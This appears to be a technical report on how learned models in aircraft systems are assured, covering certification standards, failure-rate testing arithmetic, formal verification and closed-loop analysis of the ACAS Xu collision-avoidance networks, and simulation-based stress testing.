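# Evaluating, validating and verifying machine-learning models in safety-critical aerospace and defense engineering

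## How aircraft software is shown to be safe, and why learned models do not fit

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a body of example data. In a neural network these numbers are called *weights*, and they take the place of the written rules in ordinary software. Aerospace and defense engineers have built such models to keep aircraft from colliding, find a runway in a camera image, fly a fighter, recognize targets and predict airflow. A wrong output in any of these jobs can contribute to deaths, so someone has to show beforehand that the model is good enough. Civil aviation has had a standard way of doing this for ordinary software since the early 1980s, but much of it does not apply to a *learned component*, meaning a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data.

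Engineers in this field distinguish between verification, validation and evaluation, which most people use interchangeably. *Verification* means showing that a component meets its stated requirements. For example, a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft may be required to place the near end of the runway within two meters in 99% of a fixed set of images. Engineers verify the system by running it on those images and counting how many results fall within two meters. *Validation* means showing that the requirements, or a model's predictions, are right for the intended use in the real world. Two meters may be too loose for a narrow runway in a crosswind, so engineers have to fly or analyze approaches to find out what accuracy a safe landing requires. *Evaluation* means measuring how well a component or system performs, whether or not anyone has set a requirement. For example,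 an engineer might run the system on a few hundred pictures taken at dusk to see how far its accuracy drops.

Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in a sense that has little to do with what aircraft engineers mean by it. Their "validation set" is data for tuning a model during development. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) uses the term this way.

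### From hazard to failure rate

The main American guidance on aircraft safety assessment is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It describes one way to comply with a binding rule on large airplanes, which the FAA revised in the same month in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail, and grade each failure by its effects as no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload. A hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a small number of people. A catastrophic one means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane.

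The grade limits how often the failure may happen, as an average per flight hour. The limit is about one in a thousand for minor failures, one in 100,000 for major ones, one in ten million for hazardous ones and one in a billion for catastrophic ones. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The grade also sets the *design assurance level* (DAL), which is how rigorously developers must build the function. Level A applies where the effect of failure may be catastrophic, B where it may be hazardous, C where it may be major, D where it may be minor, and E where failure has no effect on safety.

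*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, University of Stuttgart, 2024) describes a system that uses neural networks to recognize which electrical device is connected to an aircraft computer's output, based on the device's current and voltage. Mistaking the color of one LED for another does not affect safety. Classifying a dead LED as healthy is a major failure, because the computer then relies on a light that is off. Mistaking another device for an LED and powering it like one is a catastrophic failure, because the device could catch fire. The paper assigns the system level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting. The level therefore depends on how the system is used, and a model that is good enough for one use cannot be assumed to be good enough for a more dangerous one.

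The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is based on rough estimates. By the FAA's account, British regulators derived it for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at this rate, a given system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and that a modern aircraft has many such systems.

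Regulators do not ask developers to show that software meets these targets, which matters a great deal for learned components. The FAA reserves its figures for hazards that are "statistically controllable", which in practice means failures of parts such as a pump or a circuit with a known failure history. Littlewood and Strigini likewise described the one-in-a-billion requirement as excluding software faults. Software instead gets an assurance level, which determines the process its developers follow.

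### What DO-178C requires, and where learned weights break it

This split exists because software does not wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, points out that a fault is in the program from the first day and appears only when the program receives a particular input. Engineers can try every input on a simple device, but the FAA considers exhaustive testing of complex systems either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system may be in, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. It relies instead on *development assurance*, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The developer must do more of this work when the possible outcome is worse.

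DO-178 is the standard for that work on airborne software. Its publisher, RTCA, dates the standard to 1981 and the current version, DO-178C, to 2011 (*DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*). Two of its requirements matter most here.

One is traceability. Suppose the software is required to sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. The developer must be able to point to the lines of code that implement this requirement, the tests that check those lines, and the results of the tests. Every line of code must also trace back to a requirement, which is how reviewers know, as Durand and colleagues put it, that there is no extraneous code.

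The other is structural coverage. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the gear warning, three tests are enough. The warning should sound when the aircraft is low with the gear up, and stay silent when it is high with the gear up or low with the gear down. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

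*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. But software can pass verification even when the requirement behind it is wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down on a false reading from one sensor, largely as its designers had specified. Littlewood and Strigini have long been more critical of the certification process. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they summarized the logic of the previous version, DO-178B, as follows: a very low failure probability is required, admittedly nobody can prove it, and so the standard adopts "some other, insufficient method of certification". They also complained that the industry had collected little evidence on which practices reduce failures. The safety record still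 supports the process as a whole, even if nobody can say which parts of it are effective.

A neural network fits this process badly at nearly every step. The code that runs it is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats, and an engineer can trace and test it like any other code. But whether the system finds the runway depends on the weights, which can't be traced to requirements in the same way. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, list the reasons. There may be millions of weights, and no one can follow the effect of a single one on the output. Their values come from neither physics nor requirements. The network's middle layers build up representations of the data that people cannot read. Tracing a weight to a requirement would first require tracing the training data to that requirement,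 and the standard has no procedure for that.

Coverage also fails as a test of neural networks because it is too easy to achieve. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, observe that every neuron in a network helps process every input, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. For a runway detector, that test case could be a photograph of a parking lot. Requirements are also a problem, because nobody can describe in words what a runway looks like in every light. Developers instead show the model examples, which only imply the intended behavior.

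The industry has accepted this conclusion for some years. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, reviewed the existing rules for compatibility with machine learning and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, concluded that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence by themselves. The law does not exclude learned components, since the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C (ED-12 in its European edition) as one means of compliance among possible others. European and American regulators are working out what else to accept, and the US military has test policies of its own.

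Durand and colleagues propose treating the network as a black box, somewhat as engineers treat a piece of hardware. They would set a permitted failure rate and measure the network against it using test data withheld from its developers. This is a reasonable idea, and it makes the safety case depend almost entirely on testing.

### How much testing a failure rate needs

Suppose a component fails in any one trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now suppose engineers have run *n* trials and seen no failure. They still do not know *p*, but they can rule out large values, because a large *p* would have made such a clean run unlikely. Take "unlikely" to mean a chance below 5%. The largest value of *p* that survives is the solution of

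(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 such trials support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. A single failure among the *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

For equipment that works continuously, hours can take the place of trials. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the component must run for about three billion hours without failing. A year has 8,760 hours, so one aircraft flying day and night would need some 340,000 years. The same sum for each severity grade looks like this:

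| Worst effect of failure | DAL | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed (95%) | Time for one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | about 340,000 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | about 3,400 years |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 34 years |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4 months |

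A modest fleet can deal with the bottom two rows. No test program will deal with the top one.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with a slightly different calculation. They took a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour, and calculated that testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure if they tested one copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they noted that such systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Littlewood and Strigini considered how confident an observer could be in a program. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about a program, and then watches it run without failure for some length of time, has even odds that it will run that long again. To have even odds that it will run for a billion hours, this person must already have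 watched it run without failure for a billion hours.

Less critical functions need fewer trials. In an illustrative hazard table for an autonomous landing, Durand and colleagues rate a missed runway as a major failure and allow it once in 10,000 approaches. They allow this rate because the detector does not move the controls itself and conventional software checks its output. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 approaches without a missed runway would support the claim that the detector meets this limit, and a few aircraft could fly them in a year or two. Each trial must be a whole approach rather than a single image. A camera takes hundreds of nearly identical pictures on the way down, and a model that gets one right will probably get the next one right too, so counting each picture as an independent trial would greatly inflate *n*.

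People have looked for ways around these numbers since long before neural networks were involved. The obvious one is simulation, because computers can run approaches far faster than aircraft can fly them. Littlewood and Strigini granted in their 2011 review that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Such tests still leave doubt about whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers right or wrong can be trusted.

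Redundancy is another way to seek very low failure rates. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, then a majority vote among them fails about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli showed that this calculation depends on the assumption of independence, and that testing the assumption at such rates takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two networks trained on similar pictures of runways would probably have the same problem.

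The remaining evidence has to come from outside the test, such as a developer's good record or a mathematical proof. A good record is of limited help. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a person who wants to believe a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe this before testing starts. Proof can be much stronger because it covers every case within its assumptions, including those no tester would reach. But it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ from that description.

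### When the test does not match the use

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Butler and Finelli define life testing as running the equipment under actual operating conditions. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs in service, and they warn that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. With a learned component, the assumption applies to the training data as well as the trials, because the weights also come from a sample of real conditions.

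The usual first step is to write down an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which a component is meant to work, such as light, weather, speed and place. Durand and colleagues want the list to be exhaustive and to include how often each condition is expected. Suppose the ODD for a runway detector is "daylight, visibility above five kilometers, paved runways", and the detector has completed its 30,000 approaches without a miss, but all of them took place between April and October.

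In January, snow lies along the edges of the runway and covers some of the markings. The aircraft is still inside the ODD, because it is daytime, visibility is good and the runway is paved, but the pictures look like nothing in the training or test data. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. If one approach in a hundred over the year has such snow, and the model misses the runway in half of those, it fails once in 200 approaches, which is fifty times the permitted rate. The bound from the test was calculated correctly but held only for summer.

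An *edge case* is a rare or extreme condition, or combination of conditions, in which a component may fail. Suppose a low sun directly behind a wet runway blinds the camera once in 100,000 approaches. Testers who sample fairly from the whole year have only about a one in four chance of meeting this case in 30,000 approaches. It hardly matters if the function is allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches, but if the limit is once in a billion, this case alone would put the failure rate at ten thousand times the limit. Durand and colleagues recommend deliberately adding rare cases to the test set and weighting them by how likely they are in operation. This helps only with cases that someone has thought of and whose frequency is known.

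Engineers need a separate term, *range of validity*, for the conditions in which evidence shows that a model's predictions can be relied on. In the snow example, the ODD included January, but the range of validity ended in October. The team that collected the images would know this, but a pilot, or an airline that received only the ODD, would not.

This raises three questions. How can engineers find failures that are too rare to show up in ordinary testing? Under which conditions is a given model valid, and what is the evidence? How do a model's stated limits get lost between the people who build it and the people who use it? Experience with real systems, including work on collision avoidance and the loss of a space shuttle, bears on all three.

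## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

One of the most popular test cases for mathematical proofs about neural networks is a set of 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

Airliners today carry TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when one comes too close. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that TCAS II often raises false alarms. Its intended successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family. ACAS Xa is a drop-in replacement that gives climb and descend instructions. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, adds instructions to turn left or right.

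### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X computed its instructions from a model of encounters instead of writing rules for each one. The model is a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible situations, the instructions available in each, and the probability of every situation that may follow. It also assigns penalties to collisions and needless alerts. A method called dynamic programming scores each instruction at the last moment of an encounter, when the outcome is clear, then uses those scores to calculate the scores one step earlier, and so on back to the start. This produces a huge table with a score for every instruction in every situation. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and issues the instruction, or *advisory*, with the best score.

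The table is too big for the computers that would have to store it. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw output takes hundreds of gigabytes. Even after designers thinned the horizontal table of ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, it exceeded two gigabytes. The latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes these networks. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its bearing, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict",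 which means no action. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each has about 13,000 weights, so all 45 fit into roughly 2.5 megabytes.

The industry standards for ACAS Xa (2018) and ACAS Xu (2020) appear to use tables. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the specification a network must match, and they describe the open-source networks they studied as proof-of-concept approximations of early prototypes. The proofs and failures below therefore concern research networks, which no aircraft is known to depend on.

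### How a solver proves a property

A network that imitates a table will get some entries wrong. It also produces outputs for every combination of distance, angle and speed between the entries, and there are far too many combinations to test. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have. Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex as the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks.

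Property 3 is the easiest to picture. If the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the network should command a turn. To prove this, engineers first have to write it as constraints on numbers:

- Inputs: the distance and both speeds lie within stated ranges, the bearing to the intruder is close to zero, and its heading is close to the opposite of one's own.
- Outputs: "clear of conflict" does not have the best score. In these networks the lowest score wins, so at least one of the turns must score lower.

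The solver then searches for a counterexample, a set of inputs that meets the input constraints but gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If none exists, the property holds everywhere in the range.

The search is hard because each of the network's 300 units can behave in two ways. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Engineers call this function a ReLU, and they call the unit *active* in the first case and *inactive* in the second. Once every unit is known to be active or inactive, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and linear programming can quickly determine whether they have a solution that breaks the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, a 91-digit number and far too many to check one by one.

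A network with two units is small enough to work through by hand. Let *x* be the distance to an intruder straight ahead, in thousands of feet, anywhere from 0 to 4. The units calculate

*a* = ReLU(*x* − 1) and *b* = ReLU(3 − *x*).

The score for "clear of conflict" is *a* + *b*, and the score for a turn is always 1. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, so it commands a turn when *a* + *b* is greater than 1.

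A quick attempt at a proof looks at each unit separately. Both *a* and *b* can be anything from 0 to 3, so their sum might be as low as 0, and the property might fail. This estimate is too pessimistic because it ignores the fact that both units depend on the same *x*. Splitting on active and inactive units takes care of that:

| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Possible when | *a* + *b* | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
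| Inactive | Active | *x* is at most 1 | 3 − *x* | 2 |
| Active | Active | *x* is between 1 and 3 | (*x* − 1) + (3 − *x*) = 2 | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | *x* is at least 3 | *x* − 1 | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | never, since *x* cannot be both below 1 and above 3 | – | – |

The sum never falls below 2, so the network commands a turn at every distance in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody tested. If a turn scored 2.5 instead of 1, the same table would yield a counterexample at *x* = 2, where "clear of conflict" would have the lower score, 2, and be selected.

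A practical solver must avoid most of the splitting. Reluplex begins without deciding which units are active, uses the linear solver to find a candidate answer, repairs the units whose outputs break the ReLU rule, and splits only on those that repeatedly need repair. Later tools first calculate upper and lower limits for every unit. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 0.5, unit *a* is always inactive and unit *b* always active, which leaves a single case. These methods still scale badly in the worst case, and Christensen and colleagues note that the computation Reluplex requires grows exponentially with the size of the network.

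### What the tools can settle now

Developers of such tools compete every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The competition still includes the ten ACAS Xu properties. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes 186 questions. The original attempts to answer them took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

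In 2026 the organizers allowed 116 seconds per question. Three of the thirteen tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186 questions, mostly within a few seconds. One of the slowest took them between 13 and 18 seconds. The property holds in 139 cases. In the other 47, about a quarter of the total, the tools found inputs for which the network violates a property written by its designers' colleagues. Anyone can confirm these violations by running the network on those inputs.

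With five inputs and 300 units, ACAS Xu is now easy to verify. Image-processing networks are much harder. The best tool settled 38 of 60 questions about image classifiers, though the organizers had picked many of the questions because they were difficult.

The proofs may also fail to hold for the network as it actually runs, because most solvers reason about exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after every operation. The ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. Suppose a proof establishes that "clear of conflict" always scores at least 0.00000001 higher than a turn, so that the turn is preferred because it has the lower score. If both scores are close to 1, they can come out identical in 32 bits. The software may then pick "clear of conflict" because it comes first in the list, and the aircraft would fly straight on even though the theorem is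 correct for exact numbers.

This problem led the organizers to change their rules in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. Now the inputs must meet the constraints exactly, and the organizers run the network on them in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the opposite. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs this close to the boundary, the answer can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network. A flight computer would add its own rounding, so a proof carries over to the aircraft only if the scores differ by more than the rounding error or the tool includes rounding in its calculation, as PyRAT does when it runs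 on an ordinary processor.

The tools also contain ordinary bugs. Over the whole main track, NeuralSAT returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum returned 58, and α,β-CROWN returned one. Vibecheck returned none and finished second overall, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, agreement between several independent tools, which the ACAS Xu results have, is probably the best evidence available.

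### How likely is a bad input?

A violation shows that at least one input breaks the property, but it does not show whether aircraft encounter such inputs every day or almost never. *Probabilistic verification* calculates how likely the network is to satisfy a property when its inputs vary at random, for example because of sensor noise.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the inputs follow a bell curve. Their program divides the input space into boxes and tries to prove that the property holds everywhere in a box or fails everywhere in it. A standard formula gives the probability that an input falls in a given box. If the boxes where the property is proved to hold have a total probability of 97%, and those where it is proved to fail have 1%, the probability that the property holds is between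 97% and 99%. The program then divides the most probable undecided box further, and repeats this until the total probability of the undecided boxes is small enough.

The main difficulty is choosing where to cut the input space. Cutting it evenly wastes computation on regions that are safe throughout, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Li and colleagues instead sample points, keep those whose outputs are close to violating the property, and place the cuts between the safe and unsafe ones. They report a speedup of up to ten times over basic methods on test problems that include ACAS Xu.

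The result is a guaranteed range, whereas random testing gives only a statistical estimate. But the guarantee depends on the bell curve being accurate, much as the 3/*n* rule depends on the trials being representative. The program also has to work within a bounded region, and Li and colleagues suggest one that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. That could leave out up to one case in 100,000, so a claim of one failure in a billion would need a far larger region.

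### Working backward from a collision

All of these proofs concern a single output of a single network. Engineers call this *open-loop* testing. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes what the network receives a second later. A *closed-loop* test includes this feedback. Without it, the networks could satisfy all ten properties at every moment and the aircraft could still collide. For example, Property 3 requires a turn when an intruder approaches head-on, but the turn may be too late, or the next network may reverse it.

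Bak and Tran tried to prove that the complete system prevents near mid-air collisions, which they define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. To give the networks the best chance, they assumed perfect sensors, an own aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

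A forward search would have to follow every possible encounter from its beginning. Bak and Tran began with the collisions and worked backward:

1. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 pieces. In one piece, for example, the own aircraft is in a particular quarter of the 500-foot circle, flying at 300 to 400 feet per second on a heading between 30 and 31.5 degrees, and the last advisory was a weak left turn.
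2. For each piece, the program calculated every state from which a weak left turn would have brought the aircraft there one second later. The motion is simple enough to reverse exactly.
3. It ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which they really would have commanded a weak left turn.
4. It repeated the process, second by second, until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

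If no earlier states remain, no encounter can lead to that collision. If the search gets back to 60,760 feet, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision.

The program rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which keeps the number of states finite. A collision in this rounded system might not occur in the original, so Bak and Tran replayed each one without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again. They show that this process must end with either a proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original.

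It ended with real collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, as a property like number 3 would require, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the intruder comes from behind while the own aircraft is already moving away from its path. The system commands a turn back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the turn.

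In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause of the failure. Christensen and colleagues suspect the same jump of causing errors in their horizontal networks, and they propose using the sine and cosine of each angle as inputs instead, since these do not jump.

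Most of the collisions occurred when the own aircraft was slow, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety only for high own speeds. They proved it for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes of computing. The proof applies only to the rounded system. It also has little practical use, because almost the entire proven range lies above 600 knots (1,013 feet per second), which Christensen and colleagues give as the maximum ground speed covered by the ACAS Xu standard. At 964 feet per second, just below the proven range, Bak and Tran found another collision in the original networks.

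Bak and Tran also tried ordinary simulation, running 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in level flight. Each batch found about 17 collisions on average. Another 100 batches, with the aircraft also closing vertically, found only about seven collisions in total, so at least nine out of ten batches found none. By the 3/*n* rule, an engineer with one of those clean batches could have claimed a collision rate of at most one in 500,000 encounters, and would have had no hint of the flaw. None of the simulated collisions with vertical closure involved an own aircraft faster than 343 feet per second. Plain random sampling therefore missed all the high-speed collisions, though more directed ways of searching simulations exist.

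The designers had also compared the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters drawn from realistic traffic. This is a sensible measure of overall benefit, but it gives only the net change, so it does not separate any new collisions the system might cause from the many it might prevent.

### A network with a table of its errors

One response to these failures is to stop relying on the network where it is known to be wrong. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied a design for doing this, the *safety net*, which an earlier group had proposed for ACAS Xu in 2021. They run the network on every point of the original table's grid and compare its advisory with the correct one. Wherever the two differ, they store the correct advisory in a small extra table. In flight, the computer checks the extra table first and runs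 the network only if it finds no entry. The combination gives the correct advisory at every grid point, however bad the network is, although a worse network needs a bigger extra table.

This also removes the usual worry about training data. The networks learn from every point on which they will ever run, so Christensen and colleagues want them to memorize the answers and use the same data for training and testing.

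They built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. Sizes are in MiB, which is slightly more than a million bytes:

| System | Grid points | Network agrees with table | Networks | Extra table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (40 networks) | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 | 1.54 | 4.76 |
| Vertical (9 networks) | 36 million | 97.77% | 1.44 | 221.40 | 222.83 |

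Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) that a purely table-based ACAS X would need. The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than that and the vertical one about 18 times smaller, and both would fit into existing flight computers.

The comparison overstates how much space the safety nets save, because the four GiB figure is for a much bigger problem. The simplified horizontal system has only 2.2 million grid points. A list of the correct advisory at each point, with one byte per advisory, would take up about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net, and would give the same answers. For the vertical system, the list would take up about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format could reduce the vertical safety net to 20 MiB, so the networks might save some space there. Whether they would save much on the full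 problem is unknown.

The full problem is far larger, mainly because of speed. The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in their study, and they warn against treating their figures as the size of a real system. Fixing the speeds can also hide failures. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute when the speeds were fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, but collisions appeared when the speeds could vary.

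The guarantee of correct advisories also holds only at the grid points. A real aircraft is nearly always between them, and the safety net then uses the nearest point. The grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart, so the system may place an intruder up to 4.5 degrees from its true direction. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that is a sideways error of about 3,100 feet, six times the radius of a near mid-air collision. The original tables handle this better because the computer interpolates between neighboring scores. The 2021 version of the safety net also handled it better, because its developers proved agreement over whole boxes of the input space, though only for one pair of speeds and with no vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension to continuous inputs for later work. This matters because they argue that a safety net meets the European regulator's demand for evidence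 across the whole ODD.

Even a safety net that matched the table everywhere would repeat the table's mistakes. Checking that it matches is verification, with the table as the requirement. Validation means establishing whether its advisories keep real aircraft apart, which depends on how well the designers' model of an encounter matches what pilots and aircraft do.

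## ACAS X stress tests: searching simulation for rare collisions

Engineers can estimate how often a collision-avoidance system fails by simulating random encounters and counting the collisions, but when collisions are rare this takes an enormous number of runs. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*. In *N* runs there will be about *pN* failures, give or take √(*pN*), so the relative error of the estimate is about

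√(*pN*) / *pN* = 1/√(*pN*).

For an error of 10%, *pN* has to be 100, so *N* = 100/*p*. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule. If *p* is one in a million, engineers need 100 million runs. The 3/*n* rule requires three million, but it gives only an upper bound.

Finding rare failures takes a lot of computing even in toy problems. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) needed two billion runs, or 520 days of computing on a single processor core, to collect about 1,000 failures of a simple simulated moon lander that misses its pad roughly once in 1.8 million attempts.

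### Encounter models

The random encounters come from an *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft fly when they are near each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers built the models used for ACAS X. They took nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters, and fitted probabilities to variables such as speed, altitude and turn rate. The fit has to preserve the relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. To generate an encounter, the computer draws starting positions and speeds from one part of the model, then uses another part to draw how the motion changes each second.

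The simulators count near mid-air collisions. The horizontal limit is again 500 feet, but the vertical limit here is 100 feet. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events are actual collisions.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous events more often than they really occur, then correcting the estimate for the difference. Suppose an intruder suddenly climbs toward the other aircraft in one encounter out of 10,000, the avoidance system fails in one in 100 of those encounters, and no other encounter ends in a collision. The collision probability is then one in a million, and estimating it to within 10% takes 100 million ordinary runs.

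Now rig the simulator so that the sudden climb happens in half of all runs. To correct for this, each run with a climb gets a weight equal to the climb's real probability divided by its rigged one:

*w* = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

In 20,000 rigged runs, about 10,000 include the climb and about 100 of those end in a collision. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. It has the same 10% error as before but needs only one five-thousandth as many runs.

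However, someone has to know which events to make common. An encounter may last 50 seconds, and either pilot may turn, climb or change speed in each second. The engineers are still trying to find out which combinations of these maneuvers are dangerous.

### How adaptive stress testing works

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for those combinations automatically. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes it more fully. It is a form of *falsification*, which means searching for a failure instead of trying to prove that none exists. Other falsification methods usually look for the most severe failure, while this one looks for the most likely. Lee and colleagues explain this choice with the example of an oncoming car, which can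 always swerve into your lane at the last moment, so learning that a collision is possible is not very informative.

The simulator contains two aircraft, each with sensors, a copy of the avoidance software, a pilot and a model of how the aircraft moves. It advances one second at a time. It draws the starting positions from the encounter model and keeps them fixed for the whole search.

The search can vary only how the pilots turn, climb and change speed. After an advisory, the pilot continues as before for five seconds and then follows the vertical instruction perfectly, while the search still controls turns and speed. Everything else is deterministic, and the sensors have no noise.

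Each simulated encounter gets a score, or *reward*, made up as follows:

- For every second, it receives the logarithm of the probability of what the pilots did.
- If it ends in a near-collision, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If it does not, it loses points equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft.

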